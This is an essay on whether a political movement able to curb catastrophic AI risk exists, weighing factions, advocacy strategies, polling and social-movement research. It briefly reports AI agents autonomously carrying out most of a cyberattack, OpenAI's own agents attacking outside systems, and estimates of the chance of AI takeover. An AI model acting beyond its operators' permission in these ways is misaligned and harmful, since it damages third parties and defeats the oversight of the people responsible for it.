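# Whether a political movement able to manage catastrophic AI risk exists, and what would show it is on track

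## The claim and how it can be tested

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because of how it behaves. The worry is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these companies say they are working towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

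Catastrophic AI risk includes misuse and loss of control. Misuse is easier to picture. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) cites a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on their own. It also cites controlled demonstrations in which AI tools gave non-experts step-by-step instructions for making biological weapons. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. Neither has caused a catastrophe, and AI researchers disagree about how likely one is.

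Many people who take the risk seriously now think that politics is the harder part of the problem. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (mid-2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argued that good safety practices already exist but companies racing one another do not adopt them, so somebody outside the companies has to enforce them. For several years, AI risk researchers and activists have circulated a claim about whether anybody with power will do so, and who could make them.

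### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that no political force exists that could prevent an AI catastrophe. The weak version is that a political force is forming, but too slowly, or around demands that would not prevent a catastrophe even if governments met them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made an early, strong statement of the claim in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". Tech Newsday used his line on the subject in its headline, *No “crack team” coming to save us from AI mistakes* (2024). His complaint was more about a lack of competent people in charge than a lack of mass support. In June 2025, a researcher at Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that AI faced "no movement holding it to account, no mass mobilization".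 The article covered job losses and surveillance as well as runaway AI, so its claim was broader than the lack of a movement on catastrophic risk.

*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, no government had mustered anything like a serious response to AI risk. The page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It suggests that each side is waiting for the other, because policymakers assume that the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry assume that regulation will fix the problem.

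Similar statements continued in 2026. In April, Kuperman asked in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) how anyone expected ambitious AI regulation to pass without a political movement behind it. In May, the founder of a new group, Sapiens First, wrote in *A political movement will save us from extinction* (2026) that "our politics is not ready", even if both US parties agreed on what to do. The CeSIA essay estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is a guess by someone whose think tank exists to hold such conversations, a conflict of interest the essay declares at the top.

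The weak version takes more varied forms. Two sources describe a public that wants more action on AI than politicians have delivered. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* starts from a Gallup poll of October 2025, in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and contrasts this with stalled or shrinking legislation in the US, the UK and the EU. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, from September 2026, a candidate for Congress complained that voters were eager for a national AI strategy and that neither party had offered much of one.

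Others think the political energy is misdirected. Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a popular movement would drift towards whatever angers people most about technology and lose sight of catastrophic risk. After the US midterms of November 2026, which went well for candidates who favour AI regulation, the Center for AI Safety cautioned in *AISN #85* that the data-centre limits voters had backed may do little about the worst dangers. Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that a coalition against dangerous AI exists but has so far mainly sped AI up.

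David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, read the same months more hopefully. He told a party conference after the midterms that "we're watching the birth of a new political issue", according to Riccardi's Associated Press report, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Shor may well be right, but that would not count against the weak version of the claim, since a new political issue can emerge late or become attached to the wrong demand.

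### What counts as a movement

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "movement" to mean different things. One is public opinion about AI, as measured by polls. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, cited in Savage Minds' *AI Populism is Coming*, 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. Such opinion puts no pressure on anybody until someone organises the people who hold it.

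A policy community is the set of researchers, think tanks and lobbyists who work on an issue, with or without a public following. AI safety has had one for years. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, describes its method as an "inside game" of taking jobs at the AI companies, advising governments and arguing for caution in private. The community is small. In *The Flood*, Leicht counted only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington in July 2026, most of them using the same narrow tactics.

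A movement is a set of organised groups with a public following that press those in power for a shared change over years. This definition excludes policy communities, which lack a public following, and public moods, which lack organisation. Leicht explains that a senator who meets 5,000 committed activists is interested in them as a sign of a much larger feeling among voters, rather than for their own 5,000 votes. This works only if the activists look like real constituents rather than a hired crowd.

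Isolated acts do not add up to a movement either. Hollywood writers struck over AI-generated scripts in 2023, Google employees walked out over a Pentagon drone project, and activists got San Francisco to ban facial recognition. According to Waging Nonviolence, these efforts never connected with each other. A young man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and Savage Minds describes him as a symptom.

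### The camps

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) is a map that divides the people fighting over American AI policy into six camps. Kate Gage is executive director of Higher Ground Institute, which publishes and updates the map.

Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they want binding rules on the frontier companies now and want the issue to be bipartisan. AI populists, mostly on the left, start from the question of who has power. They object to the people who control AI more than to the technology, and they recruit through fights over data centres. Populists on the right share some of that anger. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their worries as displaced workers, an unaccountable elite and harm to families, and admits that their proposals are sometimes vague. Their loudest voice is Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist.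 Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* quotes a broadcast in which he says he wants AI "stopped, slowed down".

AI ethics groups concentrate on harm AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Their views of catastrophic risk range from lukewarm to hostile. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most mental work) as the sole focus. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about present systems.

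The industry's deregulatory wing, which Gage calls the Tech Right, expects abundance from AI and thinks that regulation protects big incumbents and helps China. It wants pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House has listened to it even though it doesn't bring a bloc of voters. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, regards that lack of voters as a weakness, and some of the wing's sympathisers want to fix it. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence* puts the natural pro-AI base at 30% of the electorate and discusses ways to widen it. Pragmatists, the last of Gage's six groups, shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

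Groups that want a pause or a ban should be counted separately. PauseAI and Stop AI organise protests, and MIRI argues for shutting down the race to superintelligence. The September edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* describes a dispute within the safety camp between those who want to "shut it all down" and a side that includes Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving. It is hard to count a group that wants Anthropic to stop as part of the same force as one that takes its money, even if they agree about the danger.

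In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier distinguishes only three camps, based on their vocabulary. But vocabulary can mislead, because camps use the same word differently. According to Gage's glossary, "safety" means preventing extinction to one camp, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the Tech Right takes it to mean an attempt by big companies to capture their regulators. Support for "AI safety" in a poll or from a politician could therefore be support for any of these aims.

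### Four tests

A movement able to manage catastrophic AI risk would have to pass four tests of what it has achieved. The five ingredients in the Waging Nonviolence article (grievances, trigger events, leaders and stories, resources, and political openings) instead describe the conditions under which a movement spreads quickly.

Support means that enough people care enough about the risk to act or vote on it. This depends largely on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about or vote on, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. The climate movement passed this test when Greta Thunberg's lone protest of 2018 grew into school strikes by huge numbers of students around the world. For catastrophic AI risk, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, describes a result that counts as failure. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential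 risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. There are some signs of support, such as the 73-year-old watermelon grower who told the candidate in The New Republic, unprompted, that "rogue bots" might kill everyone. That is one anecdote, but hundreds of such conversations, in districts where they decided votes, would be a pass.

Organisation means having groups that can mobilise those people behind a shared demand aimed at catastrophic risk. Climate campaigners have the Climate Action Network, with more than 2,500 member organisations in over 150 countries, and a common goal of slowing and reversing global heating. By contrast, the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer, and its demand was conditional, asking chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone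 else does too.

Leverage means that officials or companies change costly decisions because of public pressure. The best American example of passing this test is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, against the wishes of much of the industry. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached senators through Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and says PauseAI played only a slight part. The vote therefore showed leverage, but little of it belonged to the people most worried about catastrophe. California's SB 1047 failed the test in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and keep a means of emergency shutdown. The frontier companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*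 (2026) treats the veto as proof that moderate requests fail without public pressure behind them. Access is also part of this test. Humans First, an advocacy group, presents itself as the voice of President Trump's base, but a source quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) said that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House.

Delivery is the hardest test to pass. It requires binding rules on frontier AI, enforced before the dangers they address arrive. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a transparency regime for AI developers, but President Trump rescinded it. A pass would look something like a regulator using statutory powers to hold back a model that had failed a required safety test, before any comparable model had done serious damage. Timing matters as much as enforcement. Kuperman gives the example of asbestos, which was long known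 to cause cancer and was killing thousands of Americans a year while Congress delayed. The Environmental Protection Agency banned the chrysotile form only in 2024. A late rule on asbestos still saves people in the next generation, whereas an AI rule that came after a lasting loss of human control might save nobody.

### A lower bar and a higher one

These tests are a working standard, and other people could reasonably choose a different one. If influence is enough, a political force plainly exists. Insider advocacy helped to create the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and to put testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act of 2024. Transformer notes that such wins have proved fragile, but they still show influence.

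If the standard is a worldwide halt, or anything close to it, no existing political force comes near meeting it. Yudkowsky wants a strict framework for AI development with global enforcement. The CeSIA essay reports estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how much political effort on that scale would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% under "Plan D", which is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company working on putting safety measures in place. He put it at about 7% under "Plan A", a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. These figures were tentative, and he has since revised the gap between them downwards. They still show why some people regard anything short of a treaty as failure, and why judgements about whether an adequate movement exists depend on how much risk people will tolerate.

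### Why "on track" needs a date and a demand

We can judge whether a movement is on track only if we specify the year by which it must succeed. British abolitionists, who were successful by most standards, formed their committee in 1787 and won the Act against the slave trade in 1807. A movement that began in 2026 and kept the same pace would get its law in 2046. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, thought the United States might have only three years to act, which would put the deadline in 2028. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt and colleagues published in July 2026, depends on an agreement between the US and China by 2029. People who expect dangerous AI decades from now could consider the same slow growth healthy.

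Being "on track" also means little without a specific demand. Leicht points out that road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could judge their progress by the number of road deaths. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so a campaign has to judge its progress against its own demands, which vary widely. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* identifies the core demands as control over computing power, licensing and treaties. Other campaigns ask for whistleblower protection, a halt to data centres, or a full pause. Nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 went against them, which is a clear success for a campaign to slow construction. The results count for much less in a campaign to govern how companies develop AI because, as the Center for AI Safety explains, developers can build in another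 state or country, and can also make models more capable without more computing power.

A hopeful trend can easily mislead when the demand is vague. The CeSIA essay grades policymakers on four levels: aware that serious people see a big problem (Level 0), convinced (Level 1), actively pushing for safety (Level 2), and pushing even at some personal sacrifice (Level 3). By mid-2026, forty sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate it would pass half of Congress in roughly fifteen months, well before even Beall's deadline. But the essay places those public remarks at Level 0 or 1, and it counts only about three members at Level 3.

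## Arguments over whether a movement is needed or possible

Few of the members of Congress who talk about AGI or loss of control push for safety when it would hurt their own interests, and advocates disagree about what would get the rest to do so.

### Pressure from voters

*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* argues that passing strict rules on frontier AI requires a movement that can defeat politicians in elections. Congress does not reliably pass even popular laws unless inaction threatens its members' seats. Strict AI rules would be harder to pass than most popular laws, because the subject is complicated, experts disagree about it and a rich industry opposes regulation.

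Kuperman offers two examples besides asbestos. Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still forbids it. A plurality has wanted to end the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but it has stayed in place apart from a lull under President Obama. A possible objection is that AI is different because it threatens politicians' own families. Kuperman replies that politicians know far less about AI than researchers do, and even researchers can't agree on how dangerous it is.

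These examples show that public support often achieves nothing when few people vote on the issue. But governments can also act without electoral pressure, as Britain's did. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, traces the founding of the UK's AI Security Institute and the first AI Safety Summit to repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister.

But Leicht also thinks this method no longer works. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed expert briefings. By 2025 they thought they understood it, and their aides could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. He thinks quiet deals between the parties can still deliver measures that take little money or political capital, but many of the things safety advocates want take a lot of both. If he is right, Kuperman's argument still holds for binding rules that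 take a lot of money and political capital, and the delivery test requires such rules.

Kuperman proposes running Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, for president. A commenter objected, using made-up numbers, that lobbying the likely winners is better if it has a 10% chance of producing a treaty and backing a true believer has a 1% chance of getting that person elected. Kuperman answered that the long-shot campaign makes the lobbying credible, since politicians won't care until they see that voters do.

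A Democratic primary in New York in June 2026 came close to testing these arguments. Leading the Future, a pro-industry super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), set out to defeat Alex Bores, who had championed the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Bores lost. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Leicht notes that the favourite won anyway, and that the spectacle has led congressional leaders to steer members away from the subject. The result doesn't settle much, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law.

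Kuperman would be wrong if Congress passed a costly rule on frontier AI while voters still ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns. If an incumbent lost their seat for opposing such a rule and colleagues then changed their votes, that would be strong evidence for Kuperman's view.

### Belief among officials

The head of CeSIA wants governments to force AI companies to adopt known safety measures. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that these measures would remove much of the risk, but that the officials who would have to impose them mostly don't believe in the danger. It concludes that additional time and money should go to persuading officials instead of to research.

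The claim that available measures are going unused has decent support. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic the highest score of any developer, 35%. A company that copied every good practice in the industry would score 59%. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a pathogen, but no law requires this screening. A reader doubted that such measures would be enough for more capable systems. The author agreed about superintelligence, but reasonably added that audits and incident reports are also how anyone would find out that the measures were failing.

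The essay ranks officials on four levels, from bare awareness of the risk (Level 0) to championing safety at personal sacrifice (Level 3). The author guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have not reached Level 0. A commenter proposed eight levels instead, starting with people who have never heard of the risk and separating private concern from concern on the public record. The author accepted the change, which makes progress easier to measure because anyone can check speeches and bills, whereas private conviction only comes out in conversation.

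The CeSIA essay describes two largely independent routes to political will. The "belief funnel" moves officials up the levels through repeated conversations with several people they trust. It targets the most influential policymakers and the staff, advisers and journalists around them, because a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' and a law's effect depends on the office that enforces it. The "public incentive funnel", which is Kuperman's route, makes the issue matter more to the public so that inaction hurts politicians. The author concentrates on officials because so few people are trying to persuade them. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Others would rely on a warning shot to persuade officials, meaning an AI incident serious enough to alarm people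 but not itself a catastrophe, though the author expects unprepared officials to misread one.

The essay reports that a word search of 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI found "takeover" in exactly one, but the search missed similar concerns expressed in other words. When a reader had an AI model check the submissions for meaning, it found that 108, about 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The author rechecked and kept to the narrower claim that fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or human disempowerment.

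A more serious problem is that people who believe AI is dangerous often don't act on that belief. Tegmark points out in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but their companies kept building AI. The CeSIA essay describes how about ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission that named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it, but had removed the page about risks from its own website. If committed advocates keep quiet when speaking out could hurt their cause, a minister probably will too.

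How the forty members of Congress behave could help settle this. If those who become convinced sponsor politically risky measures without a campaign in their districts, the main obstacle was a lack of belief, but if they only keep giving speeches, the main obstacle was their incentives.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht agrees that politicians need a reason to care. He denies that a popular movement would give them a useful one.

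Leicht argues that the rules that would reduce catastrophic risk change as AI does. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be asking for something unworkable. So would one founded on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation. A movement can't drop an outdated demand as quickly as a small group of experts can, because its members joined for that demand and regard a change as betrayal. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy and could not easily have moved them to another.

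A movement also needs allies to grow, but unions, environmentalists and people who dislike big technology companies have simpler and more popular demands, which would displace the movement's own. If funders visibly manufacture support, politicians will discount genuine support too. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior administration officials were already watching AI safety money and dismissing advice they could link to it. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the two as distinct, which is difficult when the same donors pay for both. He concludes that funders should keep away from movement-building and back narrow groups with real constituencies. His model is Encode, which paired youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

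In 2026 Leicht found what looks like a case of allies setting the safety movement's position. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft bill that would have written the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, given the industry pre-emption of many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the bill's safety gains. According to Leicht, most of the coalition (child-safety groups, unions, populists) would never have accepted pre-emption in exchange for narrow safety rules. The case is suggestive, but he concedes that the group may have been holding out for a better deal and that the bill would probably have failed anyway.

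A good reply to the premise about changing demands is that a movement can demand a goal and leave the wording to specialists. Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, defends the institute's 2025 statement on these grounds. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. He compares the proposed ban to laws against child pornography, where people agreed that there should be a ban before they agreed on definitions. A new training method does not make that demand out of date. But politicians can satisfy a vague demand with a law that does very little, as Leicht also warns.

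Leicht's earlier essay listed the lack of lasting public support among the reasons safety policy had no leverage, so his own alternative faces the difficulty of supplying that support some other way. By July 2026 he wanted many separate groups, each able to make the case to its own kind of politician, from national-security hawks to left-wing populists. His argument would be much stronger if a coalition pursuing an unrelated demand refused, for the sake of that demand, a binding rule on frontier AI that had the votes to pass. It would be weaker if a large campaign changed its central demand after a technical shift and kept most of its members.

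### A broad coalition, and what it might drop

Supporters of a broad coalition agree with Leicht that few people will march about superintelligence, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that politicians answer to organised constituents, and that too few people will organise over catastrophic risk alone. Enough will organise over jobs, children and data centres, and their anger about all three is directed at the same companies. So a coalition built on those grievances could get catastrophic risk onto the agenda.

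In Transformer's article on "normies", Alex McCoy of Humans First calls the everyday complaints about AI "symptoms". He sees the underlying problem as a set of investors and executives who are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, talks of taking "side roads" to that concern. A commenter on the CeSIA essay described one such route, which is to agree with someone who complains that an AI system is racist, then add that its makers couldn't fix it even if they wanted to, because they can't control how it behaves. Experiments on framing can test whether listeners actually move from complaints like this to worry about losing control of AI.

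Groups with different worries about AI may share opponents, but they often want different remedies. Mandatory outside testing could serve both a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about an AI takeover. Retraining displaced workers or halting data centres in one county would do little to change frontier development. Leicht fears an "omnicause" in which catastrophic risk is the first concern dropped when legislators bargain. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and will leave out concerns that lack an organised constituency. Existential risk already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so it has little popular support to lose.

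The movement has some expert credibility to lose. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

Bargaining over a broad AI bill would show who is right. Legislators might offer the unions and child-safety groups everything they asked for if they agree to drop a clause on testing frontier models. If those groups insist on keeping the clause, the coalition works as McCoy hopes.

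### Reasons not to act

Some critics doubt that political action would help at all. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but opposes early regulation. According to the CeSIA essay, he thinks a bias towards action locks in bad rules, and that the US government is too incompetent and self-serving to be trusted with strong ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* carried his debate with Tegmark on the subject.

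The head of CeSIA replies that the disagreement depends on how likely an AI takeover is. If the chance is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than adopting a bad rule. This argument can defend a rule that is merely wasteful, but not one that makes a takeover more likely, for instance by driving development into secrecy. We can observe whether early rules lock in. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify the models that face extra duties. Ball's worry loses force if regulators revise the threshold as training methods change, but if they keep it after it stops tracking danger, it will be an example of the lock-in he fears.

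Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, worries that campaigns can bring about what they oppose. According to the CeSIA essay, he argues that raising the alarm without concrete proposals leads people to respond in harmful ways, such as racing to build AI and founding new AI companies. Transformer reports one precedent: Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

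The CeSIA essay replies that advocates now have proposals ready, including enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. That helps, but the essay also contains evidence for Ngo's view. After Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, alarmed governments in 2026, the author saw a big push for technological sovereignty in the EU, while safety seemed to become a lower priority. Ngo's view would gain support if alarmed governments next fund national frontier models, and lose support if they fund inspectors.

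Another objection is that superintelligence is the wrong subject. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that attention to a hypothetical catastrophe comes at the expense of people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. In his view, talk of catastrophe also flatters AI companies, because it casts them as reluctant guardians of a terrible power and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. He notes that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but put its most forceful duties on the largest models. AlgorithmWatch objects more mildly to making AGI the sole focus. A related doubt comes from people who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

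O'Sullivan has a point about the companies' motives. Their leaders signed the 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing. Tegmark says he offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the US frontier companies, and none signed. The claim that catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms is weaker, at least for international politics. Of the 1,534 submissions to the UN, 518 mentioned "cyber" and 15 mentioned "superintelligence". The CeSIA essay reports that the most recent G7 meeting gave priority to child safety among AI risks, and that the ministers' declaration did not mention loss of control. Comparing countries would be a better test. If enforcement against present harms falls where governments adopt rules on catastrophic risk, and holds up elsewhere, O'Sullivan is right that one displaces the other.

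### Halting development or backing careful developers

People who agree about the danger disagree about whether to stop the frontier companies or help the most careful one stay ahead. Tegmark describes one camp as believing that competition, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so a responsible company or country should build it first. The other camp says nobody should race towards something that might be uncontrollable. In his experience, the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those for medicines, which require a developer to show that a product is safe before releasing it.

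Staff at the safety-minded companies often defend building AI by saying that progress is inevitable and that they are the people best suited to build it safely, as Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers a more specific plan from Anthropic's behaviour. The company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before going further. CA23 grants that commercial success brings influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices, but considers the plan deeply flawed. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which is very little research time to weigh against the harm of speeding up the race.

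The case for halting also has a weak point, enforcement. In the replies to Tegmark, a commenter who appears to work at OpenAI objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general, and predicted that a ban would push development into secrecy. Another complained that advocates of a ban don't address how governments would negotiate a treaty wider than any now in force while Russia is at war and China is threatening an American ally. That commenter also thought developers could learn from systems just short of superintelligence, so they would not have to get everything right at the first attempt. Advocates of a halt deny that anyone can count on learning enough from those systems.

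*Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls the two-camp framing counterproductive. Some commenters noted that "never build it" and "don't build it until it is safe" amount to the same policy for now.

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, which brought him closer to people who want frontier development stopped. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with office space, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Amodei also wanted common standards among democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments. But he insisted that pacing does not mean stopping, which some people consider necessary. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that the world needs an immediate, indefinite moratorium on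 frontier development. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote in reply to the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it. He does not address rivals who might not agree. Still, The Straits Times quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before providing outside assurance, so the companies can take some steps without a government forcing them to.

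A movement has to choose between campaigning to halt development, which means putting pressure on Anthropic along with everyone else, and backing careful developers, which requires Anthropic to prosper. The first real evidence for the careful-developer strategy would be a company that was ahead holding back a stronger model for months and using the time on safety. OpenAI temporarily paused its largest planned training run in 2026, but that is poor evidence for the strategy because the pause followed an attack on outside systems by OpenAI's own agents. Supporters of a halt would have their best answer to sceptics if the United States and China let inspectors into each other's largest data centres and the inspectors caught a violation.

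## What earlier movements achieved, and how long they took

AI campaigners often cite earlier movements as grounds for hope. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that campaigners should take encouragement from the British abolitionists, because people ended slavery even though it was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to end. But the Act of 1807 stopped only the slave trade, and slavery lasted about another three decades. We also can't judge how often movements succeed from one famous success. That takes research that counts many movements, including forgotten ones.

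### Counting wins and losses

William Gamson, an American sociologist, drew a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged those in power in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He scored each group on acceptance and new advantages. Acceptance meant that the group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent. New advantages meant that those people gained something the group had demanded. A group could win either without the other. Gamson called acceptance without new advantages co-optation. AI safety groups have good reason to watch for it, since they could be invited to summits without winning new advantages such as a binding rule on frontier AI.

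Most of the 53 groups Gamson studied won something. According to Giugni's *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (2008), Gamson found that groups did better if they had a single demand, a centralised organisation and no factional splits. Groups that used violence also tended to succeed, though that could be because groups that were already winning had less to fear from using it. Jack Goldstone then reanalysed the data and concluded that organisation and tactics made no difference, and that national crises decided when groups won. Other reanalyses supported Gamson, and some found that groups did worse when they tried to displace their opponents. This suggests that campaigns to close the frontier AI companies would do worse than campaigns to have them inspected. The argument over Gamson's findings was never settled, which isn't surprising with so few groups.

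Later research covers more cases but selects them less randomly. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviews 45 journal articles that examined 54 movements or organisations. Fifty of them had at least one positive effect on a political outcome, usually a policy. The reviewers rated the influence as strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20 and weak in 12.

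These figures probably overstate the influence of movements in general, because researchers prefer to study big ones. Only 3 of 24 analyses of the American labour, black civil rights and women's movements found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 analyses of other movements that found weak, absent or negative influence. AI safety groups clearly belong with these other movements. In 47 of the 50 positive cases, the movement's influence depended on something else, such as a favourable political alignment.

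Movements also influence some stages of lawmaking more than others. Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into getting an issue on the agenda, shaping the bill, passing it and putting it into practice, and report that protest works best at the first stage. The forty members of Congress who have talked about AGI or loss of control are evidence of success at that stage. The delivery test concerns the last two stages, passing the bill and putting it into practice.

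A demand that helps a movement grow can hurt it later. The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for old-age pensions, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but it couldn't present coherent testimony to Congress. Its demand for $200 a month attracted elderly supporters, but opponents used the figure to turn the public against the more modest bill the campaign was sponsoring. Opponents of a bill on AI testing could use a demand for an immediate halt to AI development in the same way. The campaign did better at elections, since the legislators it endorsed significantly raised spending on old-age programmes. That supports Kuperman's view that politicians respond to threats to their seats.

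Giugni describes work by the sociologist Paul Burstein that suggests the apparent effect of protest shrinks or disappears once researchers account for what the public already wanted. In another of Burstein's studies, cited in Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Congress followed public support on only half of 36 policies, and opinion had much more influence when the public opposed an action than when it favoured one. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 fits this pattern, because the public was helping to block something. A strict law on frontier AI would need the public to persuade Congress to act, which is where opinion had less influence in Burstein's study.

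Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 academics what makes movements succeed. They ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor, and 69% thought disruption was effective for issues that already have high public awareness and support. Catastrophic risk probably doesn't qualify yet, because it ranks last among the public's worries about AI.

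### The 3.5% rule

Activists often quote the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who reported in a 2013 talk that every nonviolent campaign in a large dataset had succeeded if at least 3.5% of the country's population took part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026). The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco drew a couple of hundred people at most.

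Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all of which aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. Commons Library, a resource site for activists, explains that the participation figure counts people at a campaign's largest event, usually a mass demonstration, rather than everyone who took part over the years. A campaign counted as successful only if it achieved all its stated goals soon afterwards and had visibly contributed to the result.

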